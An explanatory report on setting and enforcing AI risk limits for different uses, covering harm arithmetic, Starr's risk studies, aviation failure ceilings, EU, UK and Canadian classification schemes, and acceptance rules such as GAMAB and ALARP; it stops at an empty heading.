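# Setting and enforcing AI risk limits for different uses

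## What a risk limit is and why it differs between uses

A risk limit is the level of risk above which nobody may use a system for a stated purpose. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft and many other technologies, but mostly not for artificial intelligence. AI rules commonly require a provider (the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market) to reduce risk to an acceptable level, without specifying what that level is. Setting a limit is difficult partly because one AI system can serve very different purposes. The same language model can draft an advertisement and suggest a drug dose, and few people would want the same limit for both.

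### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. It is guidance from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) for the committees that write technical standards on how to handle safety. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

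For software that suggests drug doses, the hazard is a wrong suggestion and the harm is a poisoned or undertreated patient. The risk depends on how many patients receive suggestions, how often a suggestion is wrong, whether a pharmacist notices the error before the patient takes the drug, and how much harm the wrong dose would do. The pharmacist's check is a safeguard, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk.

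Every product carries some residual risk, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". They treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. (British regulators, who sort risks into bands and want many of them "as low as reasonably practicable", keep the two words apart.)

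That definition ties tolerable risk to a context and to a society's values, both of which change, and it gives no number. ISO/IEC want standards committees to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a safer product affordable. They also note that an employer can train workers and make them wear protective equipment, which nobody can do in a private kitchen, so the same machine may need different safeguards in the two places. Acceptable risk is in this sense a judgment, and someone with authority sets a risk limit by writing that judgment down in a form that other people can check.

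Guide 51 grew out of work on machines and appliances, and its definition of harm is too narrow for some uses of AI. A hiring program that rejects a qualified applicant may not harm anyone's health or damage any property. *Framing Risk* (2023), the first part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same two-part notion of risk. It also counts threats to civil liberties and rights as harms, which makes its list more useful for AI.

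The framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST calls tolerance "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". It tells organisations to follow any criteria the law or their sector already sets, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves if there are none. NIST's *Map*, part of the companion playbook, is firmer. It advises organisations to identify a maximum tolerance above which they will not deploy a system, or will withdraw it early, and to consider stopping if the risk is too difficult to map.

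Tolerable risk in Guide 51 depends on the values of society, whereas NIST's "risk tolerance" is an organisation's own readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. An organisation can therefore tolerate, in good faith, a risk that falls mostly on other people. When a bank's software wrongly turns down a borrower, for example, the borrower may lose a house while the bank loses only a customer.

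Few people dispute that requirements should differ between uses. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked the public about AI accountability, commenters generally favoured obligations that grow with the risk of the application, according to NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024). One group compared this with how the US drug regulator places different restrictions on different medications. The EU's AI Act, which sorts uses into tiers of risk, rests on a similar idea. But scaling obligations is weaker than setting limits, because a high-risk use can attract more testing and paperwork without anyone saying how many errors are too many.

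### One error rate in two uses

Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 10,000 uses, and people use it a million times a day. It would make 100 errors a day, or 36,500 a year.

If the system writes advertising copy, those hundred errors are misspelled product names, wrong prices and occasional embarrassing claims. Editors catch some of them, and the company can correct the rest, apologise, and refund anyone who overpaid. It may well decide that its human copywriters do worse and that the errors are acceptable.

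If the system sets drug doses, the same rate means a hundred wrong doses a day. Suppose pharmacists and nurses intercept 90 of them and one in ten of the rest seriously injures a patient (both figures are invented). The system then seriously injures one patient a day, even though 99.99 per cent of its doses are right.

The arithmetic fits in one line. Let *N* be the number of uses a day, *p* the error rate, *c* the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *s* the chance that an uncaught error does serious harm. The expected number of serious harms a day is

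*H* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*.

The formula can be rearranged to give the highest error rate compatible with a chosen level of harm: *p* = *H* / (*N* × (1 − *c*) × *s*). A health service that would accept one serious injury every hundred days (*H* = 0.01) needs an error rate of one in a million, a hundredth of the system's current rate. If it also removes the pharmacists and nurses, so that *c* falls from 0.9 to zero, it needs an error rate of one in ten million.

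### What moves a limit

Severity (*s*) accounts for most of the gap between the advertisement and the dose. The number of uses also matters but is easier to overlook. A doctor who makes one error in 10,000 prescriptions may go years between errors, but a model with the same error rate that handles a million prescriptions a day across a country makes about a hundred errors a day. Under a limit per use, total harm can grow as people use the system more, so whoever sets the limit has to say whether it applies to each use or to the total.

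Whether people catch errors in time depends on how visible the errors are and how long people have to react. The share of errors they catch can also change. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and a pharmacist who has seen thousands of correct suggestions in a row has some reason to check less carefully. A limit that relies on human checking therefore needs evidence about both the checking and the software.

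Whether an error can be reversed affects the risk limit separately from how severe the error is, though the two overlap. A refund can correct a wrong price, but a death is permanent. Some errors are only partly reversible. An agency can repay a benefit that its software stopped by mistake, but it can't reverse the eviction that followed. A regulator can start with a loose limit and tighten it as evidence comes in if errors are reversible, but otherwise the limit has to be about right before the first use.

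The formula also adds harms together, so a hundred injuries scattered over a year count the same as a hundred on one afternoon, though many people would not count them the same. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein discuss the common proposal to weight an accident that kills *N* people by *N* raised to some power above one. Such weighting moves safety money away from small accidents, which may then kill more people. They doubted that any function of the death toll alone would be adequate, citing the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but still greatly affected the whole nuclear industry. How to count clustered harms matters for AI because copies of one model share the same flaws, and a faulty update can produce a hundred errors at once.

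The right limit also depends on the alternative to using the AI system. If doctors working alone got one dose in 1,000 wrong, the imaginary dosing system would prevent 900 wrong doses a day, and a limit strict enough to forbid it would do harm. But if a simple calculator erred only once in 100,000 times, there would be little reason to use the AI system. NIST says that systems meant to augment or replace human work need a baseline of this kind, but acknowledges that baselines are hard to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The NIST playbook adds that organisations should look for alternatives that involve no AI, or no technology at all.

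Average figures for benefit and harm don't show who receives each. A patient who takes a risky drug may also get better because of it. When a screening program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears all the harm, while the employer saves staff time. This is a reason to set a stricter limit wherever one party benefits and another is harmed, but a limit can also be too strict. *Risk within Reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life and limb, warns that excessive spending on reducing a risk is likely when the people who bear the risk do not share the cost of reducing it. Left to themselves, those who profit will tend to choose too loose a limit, while those who only bear the harm may choose one that costs far more than it is worth.

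### Voluntary and involuntary risk: Starr's comparison

Whether people chose their exposure is the factor researchers have measured the longest. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to infer acceptable risk from historical data. He reasoned that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should show which risks people have accepted. If those preferences last, the statistics should also guide decisions about new technologies. Economists call this approach revealed preferences.

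Starr estimated the risk of death for a range of activities, put a dollar value on the yearly benefit of each to the average person, and plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. The curves were about a factor of 1,000 apart, so he concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly that much greater than involuntary ones. In later accounts of his work, skiing is a typical voluntary risk and food preservatives a typical involuntary one. Starr also found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

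Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*, and the results did not support the figure of 1,000. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. The curve for involuntary activities rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without that point, the exponent for involuntary activities was about six.

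Curves with such different slopes must cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risk. With these exponents, doubling the benefit changes the ratio about eighteenfold. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own exponents, because so few points cannot support a fitted curve. They also showed that changing one assumption could move a point a long way. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly criticized readers who treated those results as laws.

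A deeper objection to Starr's method is that accident records show the risks people actually ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running. The records also don't show whether people were content with those risks. Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and others therefore asked people directly. Slovic and colleagues report that people do tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial, as Starr held, but that voluntariness is one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge of the risk. People also tend to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known, so some of what Starr attributed to choice may have been an effect of control.

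These surveys also suggest that experts and the public disagree partly because they mean different things by "risk", not only because one side knows less. Experts' ratings of risk closely track yearly deaths. Laypeople can estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their idea of risk includes more than deaths.

The pattern has lasted. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated a 1978 survey of 30 activities and technologies with 83 Americans whom they recruited online. The ranking of risks had hardly changed. Dread had gained influence, and it now reflected involuntary and uncontrollable exposure more strongly than before. Individual answers sit awkwardly with Starr's ratio all the same. Respondents who had first rated the risks wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer, and thought commercial aviation could afford to be somewhat riskier. (With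 so small a sample, no single item deserves much weight.)

The evidence gives decent support for the direction of the effect but almost none for the multiplier. A regulator can defend a stricter limit for pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with a driverless car than for the passengers who ordered it, but cannot get the size of the difference from Starr. Surveys also cannot settle whether limits should follow public attitudes at all. *Risk within Reason* argues that they should not, because society overreacts to vivid, improbable dangers and to frontier technologies, and does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet.

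### What a mature limit looks like

Commercial aviation has had numerical risk limits for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large airplanes, sorts failures by their effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
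| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries; much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Some discomfort; slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | None |

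Starting at minor, each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. One airplane therefore has several limits, which differ for the same reason that the limits for the advertisement and the drug dose differ.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion figure is derived. The calculation starts with a target of less than one accident caused by system failure in ten million hours, and an assumption that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion hours. This method works only if engineers can list the failure conditions, which they can do for hydraulics and electrical power but not yet with confidence for a large language model.

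A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test, so manufacturers rely on analysis of component failures and backups. The FAA regards a calculation that meets the ceiling as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. When the agency began assigning numbers in 1982 to supplement engineering judgment, it kept an older rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds that emergency exits and lighting will fail when needed, so for this equipment the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability. This is a useful precedent for AI uses in which nobody can estimate the risk.

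The limit also applies once the airplane is in service. Some failures stay hidden until a second one exposes them, and the longer a hidden fault can persist, the greater the risk. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule behind the guidance, therefore requires manufacturers to include in the airplane's mandatory limitations the maintenance tasks that their safety analysis shows to be necessary.

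Aviation's risk ceilings work because other measures support and enforce them, and a limit for AI needs the same measures. The limit sets how much risk a given use may carry. Testing produces evidence of whether a particular system stays below it. A certificate records that someone with authority has examined that evidence and approved the system for stated conditions. Monitoring shows whether the system stays below the limit in actual use. Sanctions, from fines to withdrawal from service, give the provider a reason to act if the system exceeds the limit.

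## Describing the use that a limit covers

The FAA can set a limit per flight hour because people agree on what a flight hour is. A language model has no such unit, so anyone setting a limit for it first has to describe the use in enough detail that two readers would agree on whether a given case is covered.

### What to write down

The description starts with the intended purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, this means the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), sales material and public statements count as evidence of this purpose, alongside the manual. A description such as "supports benefit officers" is too loose to check, but an inspector can compare "flags new sickness-benefit claims that an officer should investigate" with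 what the software does.

The description next identifies the users and the people affected by errors, who are often not the same. It then states the operating conditions (the places, inputs and circumstances in which the system is approved to work) and the degree of autonomy, meaning what happens between an output and its effect on somebody. It ends with the volume of use and foreseeable misuse, which the Act's definition places outside the intended purpose.

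These entries supply the terms of the harm formula in the previous section. Volume is *N*. An error rate *p* holds only for the operating conditions in which it was measured. The users and the degree of autonomy largely determine how many errors are caught (*c*), and the circumstances of the affected people determine how often uncaught errors cause serious harm (*s*).

Organisations leave out misuse more often than any other entry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. It also describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for general-purpose models, whose abilities depend on the prompt and on the tools people connect to them.

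The table describes one language model in three uses, with invented details.

| | Drafting advertisements | Summarising discharge notes | Screening benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Write product copy for a retailer's website | Condense hospital notes into one page for the patient's family doctor | Flag new sickness-benefit claims that an officer should investigate |
| Users | Marketing staff | Hospital doctors | Case officers at a public agency |
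| Affected people | Shoppers | Patients | Claimants and their households |
| Operating conditions | English copy, written from the retailer's product data | Adult inpatients, typed English notes | New claims on the standard form |
| Autonomy | An editor approves each text | A doctor signs each summary | A flag holds back payment until an officer has looked |
| Foreseeable misuse | Inventing health claims; writing job advertisements | Signing summaries unread | Treating a flag as proof of fraud |
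| Volume | 500 texts a day | 300 summaries a day | 10,000 claims a day |

For benefit claims, the autonomy entry matters most. If the model wrongly flags one claim in a hundred, 100 households a day wait for money they are owed, even if an officer later clears every flagged claim. The description "an officer makes every decision" would be true of this system but would leave out the harm these delays cause.

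With discharge notes, the error to worry about is an omission, such as a missing drug allergy, because a family doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell that something is missing. Operating conditions also matter. An error rate measured on adult patients is a poor guide to the error rate for children, whose notes contain different drugs and doses.

### Tiers fixed in law: the EU

Few regulators could write a separate limit for every such description, so they sort uses into groups and set duties for each group. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that create non-consensual intimate images. High-risk uses will carry heavy duties from December 2027. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the rest.

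The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product under listed EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one, but only if the product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas including employment, public benefits, policing and the courts. A system can operate in one of these areas without being high-risk if its use is not listed.

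Article 6(3) then lets some listed uses out again. A provider may exempt a system that only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case, or
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system is not exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, according to the European Commission, software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistency loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters.

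Product advertisements are not on the list, so that use carries transparency duties at most. A small change in the task can alter this. If the retailer's staff ask the model to word a job advertisement from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, the Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task and exempts it. If the model chooses the qualifications itself, the system is high-risk because it affects who can get the job.

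Discharge summaries are not on the list either, so the summariser is high-risk under the Act only if it meets the conditions of the Commission's product route. If it falls outside medical-device law, it is not high-risk, even though it could omit a fatal allergy.

Benefit screening for a public agency is on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission classes fraud-flagging software as high-risk even when an officer takes over every flagged claim, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal.

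A provider cannot lower the tier just by adding a human reviewer. The system's intended purpose determines whether a use is on the list, and the reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. One of the Commission's examples fits this rule poorly. Software that summarises medical reports for an officer who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt because it only summarises and the officer must review the relevant information before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on what the officer reads. A busy officer who relies on the summary alone will miss whatever it left out, and the software will have shaped the decision.

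The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples above could still change.

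### Judgement by sector: the UK

The UK has no general list of high-risk uses, and existing regulators apply their powers within their own fields. The medicines regulator decides whether the discharge summariser is a medical device and what evidence it needs, and the data protection regulator has powers wherever a system handles personal data.

Under the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public bodies, a team first works out which laws and regulators apply in its context, considering at least human rights, equality and data protection law. It then lists possible harms and scores the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5. The team multiplies the two scores to get a risk score, which it compares with its organisation's "risk appetite". The guidance recommends that the departmental board approve this appetite, and calls defining it the most challenging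 part of the exercise.

The scores depend heavily on how the team words a risk. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5 per cent, and a 5 means one above 80 per cent. The imaginary screening system has about a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any single claimant, which scores 1. It is almost certain to wrongly flag at least one claimant tomorrow, which scores 5. If the impact is 3 in both cases, the same defect scores 3 or 15 overall. The lowest band also covers both a one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-billion chance, so the scale cannot express the differences that aviation's limits depend on.

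### A scored questionnaire: Canada

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they fully or partly automate an administrative decision. This requirement would cover the benefit screening system but not the advertising tool. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a raw score. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the system's impact level.

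| Level | Impact | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Some duties apply at every level, such as testing, monitoring and offering people a way to challenge a decision. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions.

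Suppose the department that runs the screening system gives these answers.

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 29 | 52 |
| Data | 26 | 55 |
| Total | 92 | 169 |

The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54 per cent, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points (81 per cent), it may deduct 15 per cent of the raw score. That lowers the score to 78.2, or 46 per cent, and moves the system to Level II. With 61 safeguard points (79 per cent), the department gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III, which requires more review.

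Not knowing an answer can also lower the level, because the Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If the department cannot answer questions that would have added ten points, its raw score is 82, or 49 per cent, and it reaches Level II without any credit for safeguards. A cautious scheme would give an unknown answer the highest score.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage Employment Insurance work gives a raw score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire. That score put the system at Level I, a low level that required no peer review or public notice. The European Commission classes software that assesses and prioritises applications for unemployment support as high-risk. The Canadian system would qualify if it evaluates claims, but not if it only organises the officers'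 work, and its rating could well differ between the two schemes.

### Fixed tiers or sector judgement

The best argument for fixed tiers is that they do not depend on anyone's estimate of risk. Such estimates are poor for new systems, and the organisation making the estimate usually wants it to be low. With a list, a firm can learn its duties before it spends money on a design, and a claimant has the same protection in every member state. A list can also be narrow. The European Commission stresses that most systems, even within the eight areas, fall outside the high-risk tier.

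The case for sector judgement is that a list follows the legal category of a use, which may not match the harm. The Commission counts housing benefit as an essential benefit but excludes tax relief, because tax relief is not a benefit "as such". Software that wrongly cancels a family's tax relief may cost them as much as losing housing benefit would. Lists also go out of date. The Commission reviews the list every year but has to adopt a further legal act to add a use. A medicines regulator, by contrast, can find out how often doctors read a summary before they sign it, and can set stricter requirements for an emergency department than for a foot clinic.

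Sector judgement works only if a regulator has the power and staff to exercise it. Hiring software is used in every industry and has no single sector regulator. In public benefits, the department that saves money by screening claims may also define its own risk appetite.

Fixed tiers seem better for deciding quickly who owes which duties, but sector judgement seems better for setting how much error to allow, which requires people who know, for example, how doctors use discharge notes. The EU already mixes the two, since its product route relies on the risk classes in sector law.

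### How the description fails

Some descriptions are too narrow. An agency might write that its software "suggests an order for reading claims" and leave out that the claims at the bottom go unpaid for weeks. A provider might exclude hospitals in its terms of service while its sales team demonstrates the product to doctors. The European Commission does not accept such a disclaimer if the rest of the provider's material promotes the excluded use. If the provider instead presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. The Commission also assesses modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, so splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not help the provider.

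An inspector can detect a description that is too narrow by comparing it with the sales material and the records of actual use. If the discharge summariser has approval for typed notes about adults, but a tenth of its inputs are scanned notes about children, either the description is wrong or the hospital is ignoring it.

Self-classification gives providers a more direct way to avoid duties. Under the EU Act, the provider decides whether its system qualifies for an Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk requirements. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, which lets outsiders find exempted systems that authorities have not yet examined. Authorities can demand the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The original proposal for the 2026 amendments would have reduced the registration burden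 for exempted systems, according to IPEX, a platform on which EU parliaments exchange documents. A European Parliament summary of the amendments describes simpler database entries.

A false claim to an exemption can usually be detected from the software's output. Software that ranks applicants, labels documents "useful" or recommends an outcome is doing more than a procedural or preparatory task, however it is documented. Comparing the outputs with the officers' decisions is less conclusive, because officers who agree with the software 99 times in 100 may be deferring to it or may find that it is right. A better check is to hide the output from some officers and see whether their decisions differ from those of the officers who see it.

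Even an honest description of a system's use can become inaccurate when people use the system for something else. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that gives a benefits officer facts from a file, such as the claimant's age, is exempt, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk. The same chatbot could do both, so an officer could make its use high-risk by typing a different question. A deployer (the organisation that uses a system) that changes the purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk may take on the provider's duties under Article 25, but this rule helps little if nobody notices the change. Signs of a change are new groups of users, new kinds of question in the logs, and a rise in volume that no new contract explains. A provider can also configure the chatbot to refuse legal questions, which is more reliable than telling users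 in the manual not to ask them.

Even a correct classification can mislead people who treat it as a measurement of risk. Under the EU AI Act, a system that screens benefit claims is high-risk whether it wrongly flags one claim in ten or one in 10,000. When a provider claims an exemption, the Commission does not require a separate assessment of whether the system could cause harm, and it accepts that "certain risks might remain".

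Canada's percentages count answers to a questionnaire, though they look more like measurements. Questions about data carry more points than questions about impact. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would get 60 points from those areas, or 36 per cent of the total, which on its own is only Level II. The questionnaire also changes, so a system's level could change even if its software does not. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions instead of 65. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. People mistake a classification for a measurement when they give a tier or a level in a safety file where an error rate belongs, or when they cite an unchanged classification as reassurance after the software's error rate has doubled.

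## Choosing a rule for how much risk is acceptable

A description and a legal tier do not determine how many errors are too many. Regulators in older industries decide this using a rule for judging residual risk. Several such rules are in common use, and applying different ones to the same system can lead to opposite conclusions.

In an invented example, people use an AI system a million times a year. Staff caused 50 harms a year when they did the same work without it, and the system causes 40. A safeguard costing £2 million a year would cut that to 30, or £200,000 for each harm avoided.

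| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least as good as people | Passes without the safeguard |
| No more than 10 harms a year | Fails with or without the safeguard |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Needs the safeguard unless £200,000 per harm avoided is grossly disproportionate |
| As far as possible | Needs the safeguard, whatever it costs |

The rules conflict partly because they govern different decisions. A ceiling or a comparison determines whether anyone may use the system, while ALARP and "as far as possible" determine how much more the provider must do to make it safer.

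### A fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies equally to every firm, and no firm can exceed it by arguing that safety costs too much. A ceiling on each person's risk also protects that person, no matter how much everyone else would gain from exceeding it.

Aviation engineers set their risk limit by working backwards from a target accident rate. German railway engineers used another method, minimum endogenous mortality, which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes. They started with the death rate of the people least likely to die, children between about five and fifteen, and put it at 2 in 10,000 a year. They reasoned that a new technical system should not noticeably raise that rate. Assuming that one person might depend on about 20 such systems, they allowed each system a twentieth of the rate, or one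 death per 100,000 people a year.

If every harm in the example is a death, and a million different people each use the system once a year, that limit is ten deaths a year, the same as in the table. The method is appealing because the limit doesn't depend on an industry's costs or past record. But the one-twentieth share is a guess, and nobody has counted the AI systems that affect an ordinary person's life. The death rate in that age group has also fallen well below 2 in 10,000 in most of Europe, so a regulator would have to decide whether to lower the limit too. And the method can't be used when the harm is a lost job or a late benefit payment, because there is no natural rate to start from.

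The example also shows that a ceiling can increase harm. A ceiling of ten harms a year forbids the AI system whether it causes 40 or 30, so the work goes back to staff, who cause 50. If the regulator held staff to the same ceiling, nobody would be allowed to do the work. A strict ceiling is easier to defend when people can do without the system, or when a single failure would be a catastrophe. A ceiling also gives a provider that causes nine harms a year no reason to spend even £1,000 to prevent one of them.

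### At least as good as what exists

A rule from French railways avoids the first of these problems. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. Ziosi and colleagues cite it as an established rule that resembles the comparisons AI developers now make. In the example, the staff are the equivalent of the existing transport system.

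Applying GAMAB does not require putting a price on a life or deriving a risk limit from first principles. People already live with the existing level of risk, and a system that passes will not add to the total if use stays the same. The AI system in the example would prevent ten harms in its first year, even though its provider would not yet have settled the argument about the safeguard.

The word "overall" allows a designer to accept more risk in one place in return for less in another. A driverless train might obey signals better than a human driver but be worse at noticing somebody on the track. If total deaths fall, the train meets the rule, even though people on the track are in more danger. An AI system can likewise meet the rule by making fewer errors than staff did, even if those errors affect different people.

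The result also depends on the baseline. The AI system passes when compared with staff who cause 50 harms, but it would fail when compared with a rival AI system that causes 25. Rules for driverless cars often use a careful and competent driver as the baseline, who is safer than the average driver. The baseline can also change over time. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic among developers of general-purpose models, who may measure a new model's added risk against their own previous model or a competitor's. Each model can then look acceptable while the total risk rises.

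Growth in use can have the same effect. If the AI system is so cheap that people use it two million times a year, it causes 80 harms, 30 more than the staff did, but still passes if harms are compared per use. GAMAB also gives a provider no reason to improve on the baseline. The provider in the example could remove safeguards until the system caused 50 harms a year and still pass.

### Weighing costs against benefits

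Cost-benefit analysis does give a reason to improve, up to a point. The provider adds a safeguard if the harm it prevents is worth more than the safeguard costs. If *C* is the yearly cost, *B* the number of harms avoided and *V* the value of avoiding one harm, the provider should act when

*C* < *B* × *V*.

Economists usually derive *V* for a death from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 a year to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British government figures are also in the low millions. With *V* at £2 million, the safeguard in the example costs £2 million and prevents £20 million of harm, so it is clearly worth buying. If the harm is instead a late payment that costs somebody £500, the safeguard prevents only £5,000 of harm, and few people would want a public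 agency to buy it.

The case for this rule is that money spent on one safeguard can't be spent on another. An agency that pays £2 million to prevent ten late payments could probably have done far more good by hiring staff to answer the telephone. A ceiling or a comparison does not reveal this kind of waste.

However, a cost-benefit total doesn't show who pays and who is harmed, and the provider usually supplies the estimates behind it. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is ill suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms nobody can quantify. An invasion of privacy has no agreed monetary value, and an analyst who leaves it out in effect values it at zero.

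### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law also weighs cost against risk, but it strongly favours safety. This approach dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall in an underground roadway. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), guidance for pipeline operators, quotes the Court of Appeal's reasoning. The court weighed the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and gave less weight to the burden of those measures as the risk grew. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then made "so far as is reasonably practicable" the general test of an employer's duty to workers and the public.

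*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains how inspectors apply the test. An operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. The only acceptable reason is that the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Lost profit counts as part of the sacrifice, but the operator's ability to pay is not considered. A start-up would therefore face the same test as a large company.

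No court or statute defines "gross". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, insists in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that the disproportion must always be gross, but it gives no definition either. The best-known figures come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who gave evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to ONR, Locke suggested that the cost could be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher.

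If *d* is Locke's factor, the provider must add the safeguard unless *C* is greater than *d* × *B* × *V*. The table shows the lowest value of a harm at which the provider in the example would have to spend the £2 million.

| Test | Factor *d* | Safeguard required if one harm is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit | 1 | £200,000 |
| ALARP, low risk to the public | 2 | £100,000 |
| ALARP, higher risk to the public | 10 | £20,000 |

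So whichever factor applies, the safeguard is required if the harm is a death and not required if the harm is a £500 delay. The choice of factor matters for harms in between, such as a broken wrist or a wrongly refused loan.

The answer also depends on which options the provider compares. Suppose a simpler version of the safeguard costs £300,000 and prevents six of the ten harms, or £50,000 per harm avoided. The remaining £1.7 million prevents only four more, at £425,000 each. A provider that considered only the full safeguard could reject all of it as too expensive. ONR expects operators to consider partial measures for this reason, and to start with the safest option and work down.

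ONR does not decide by arithmetic alone. Most operators never need the arithmetic, because they can follow "relevant good practice", the controls that normally satisfy the law in similar circumstances. This standard is lower than the best practice available. For a novel hazard, good practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to argue the rest from first principles. Many uses of AI are novel, so an AI provider would rely on such arguments far more than a pipeline company does, and an inspector would have to read them.

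#### The bands

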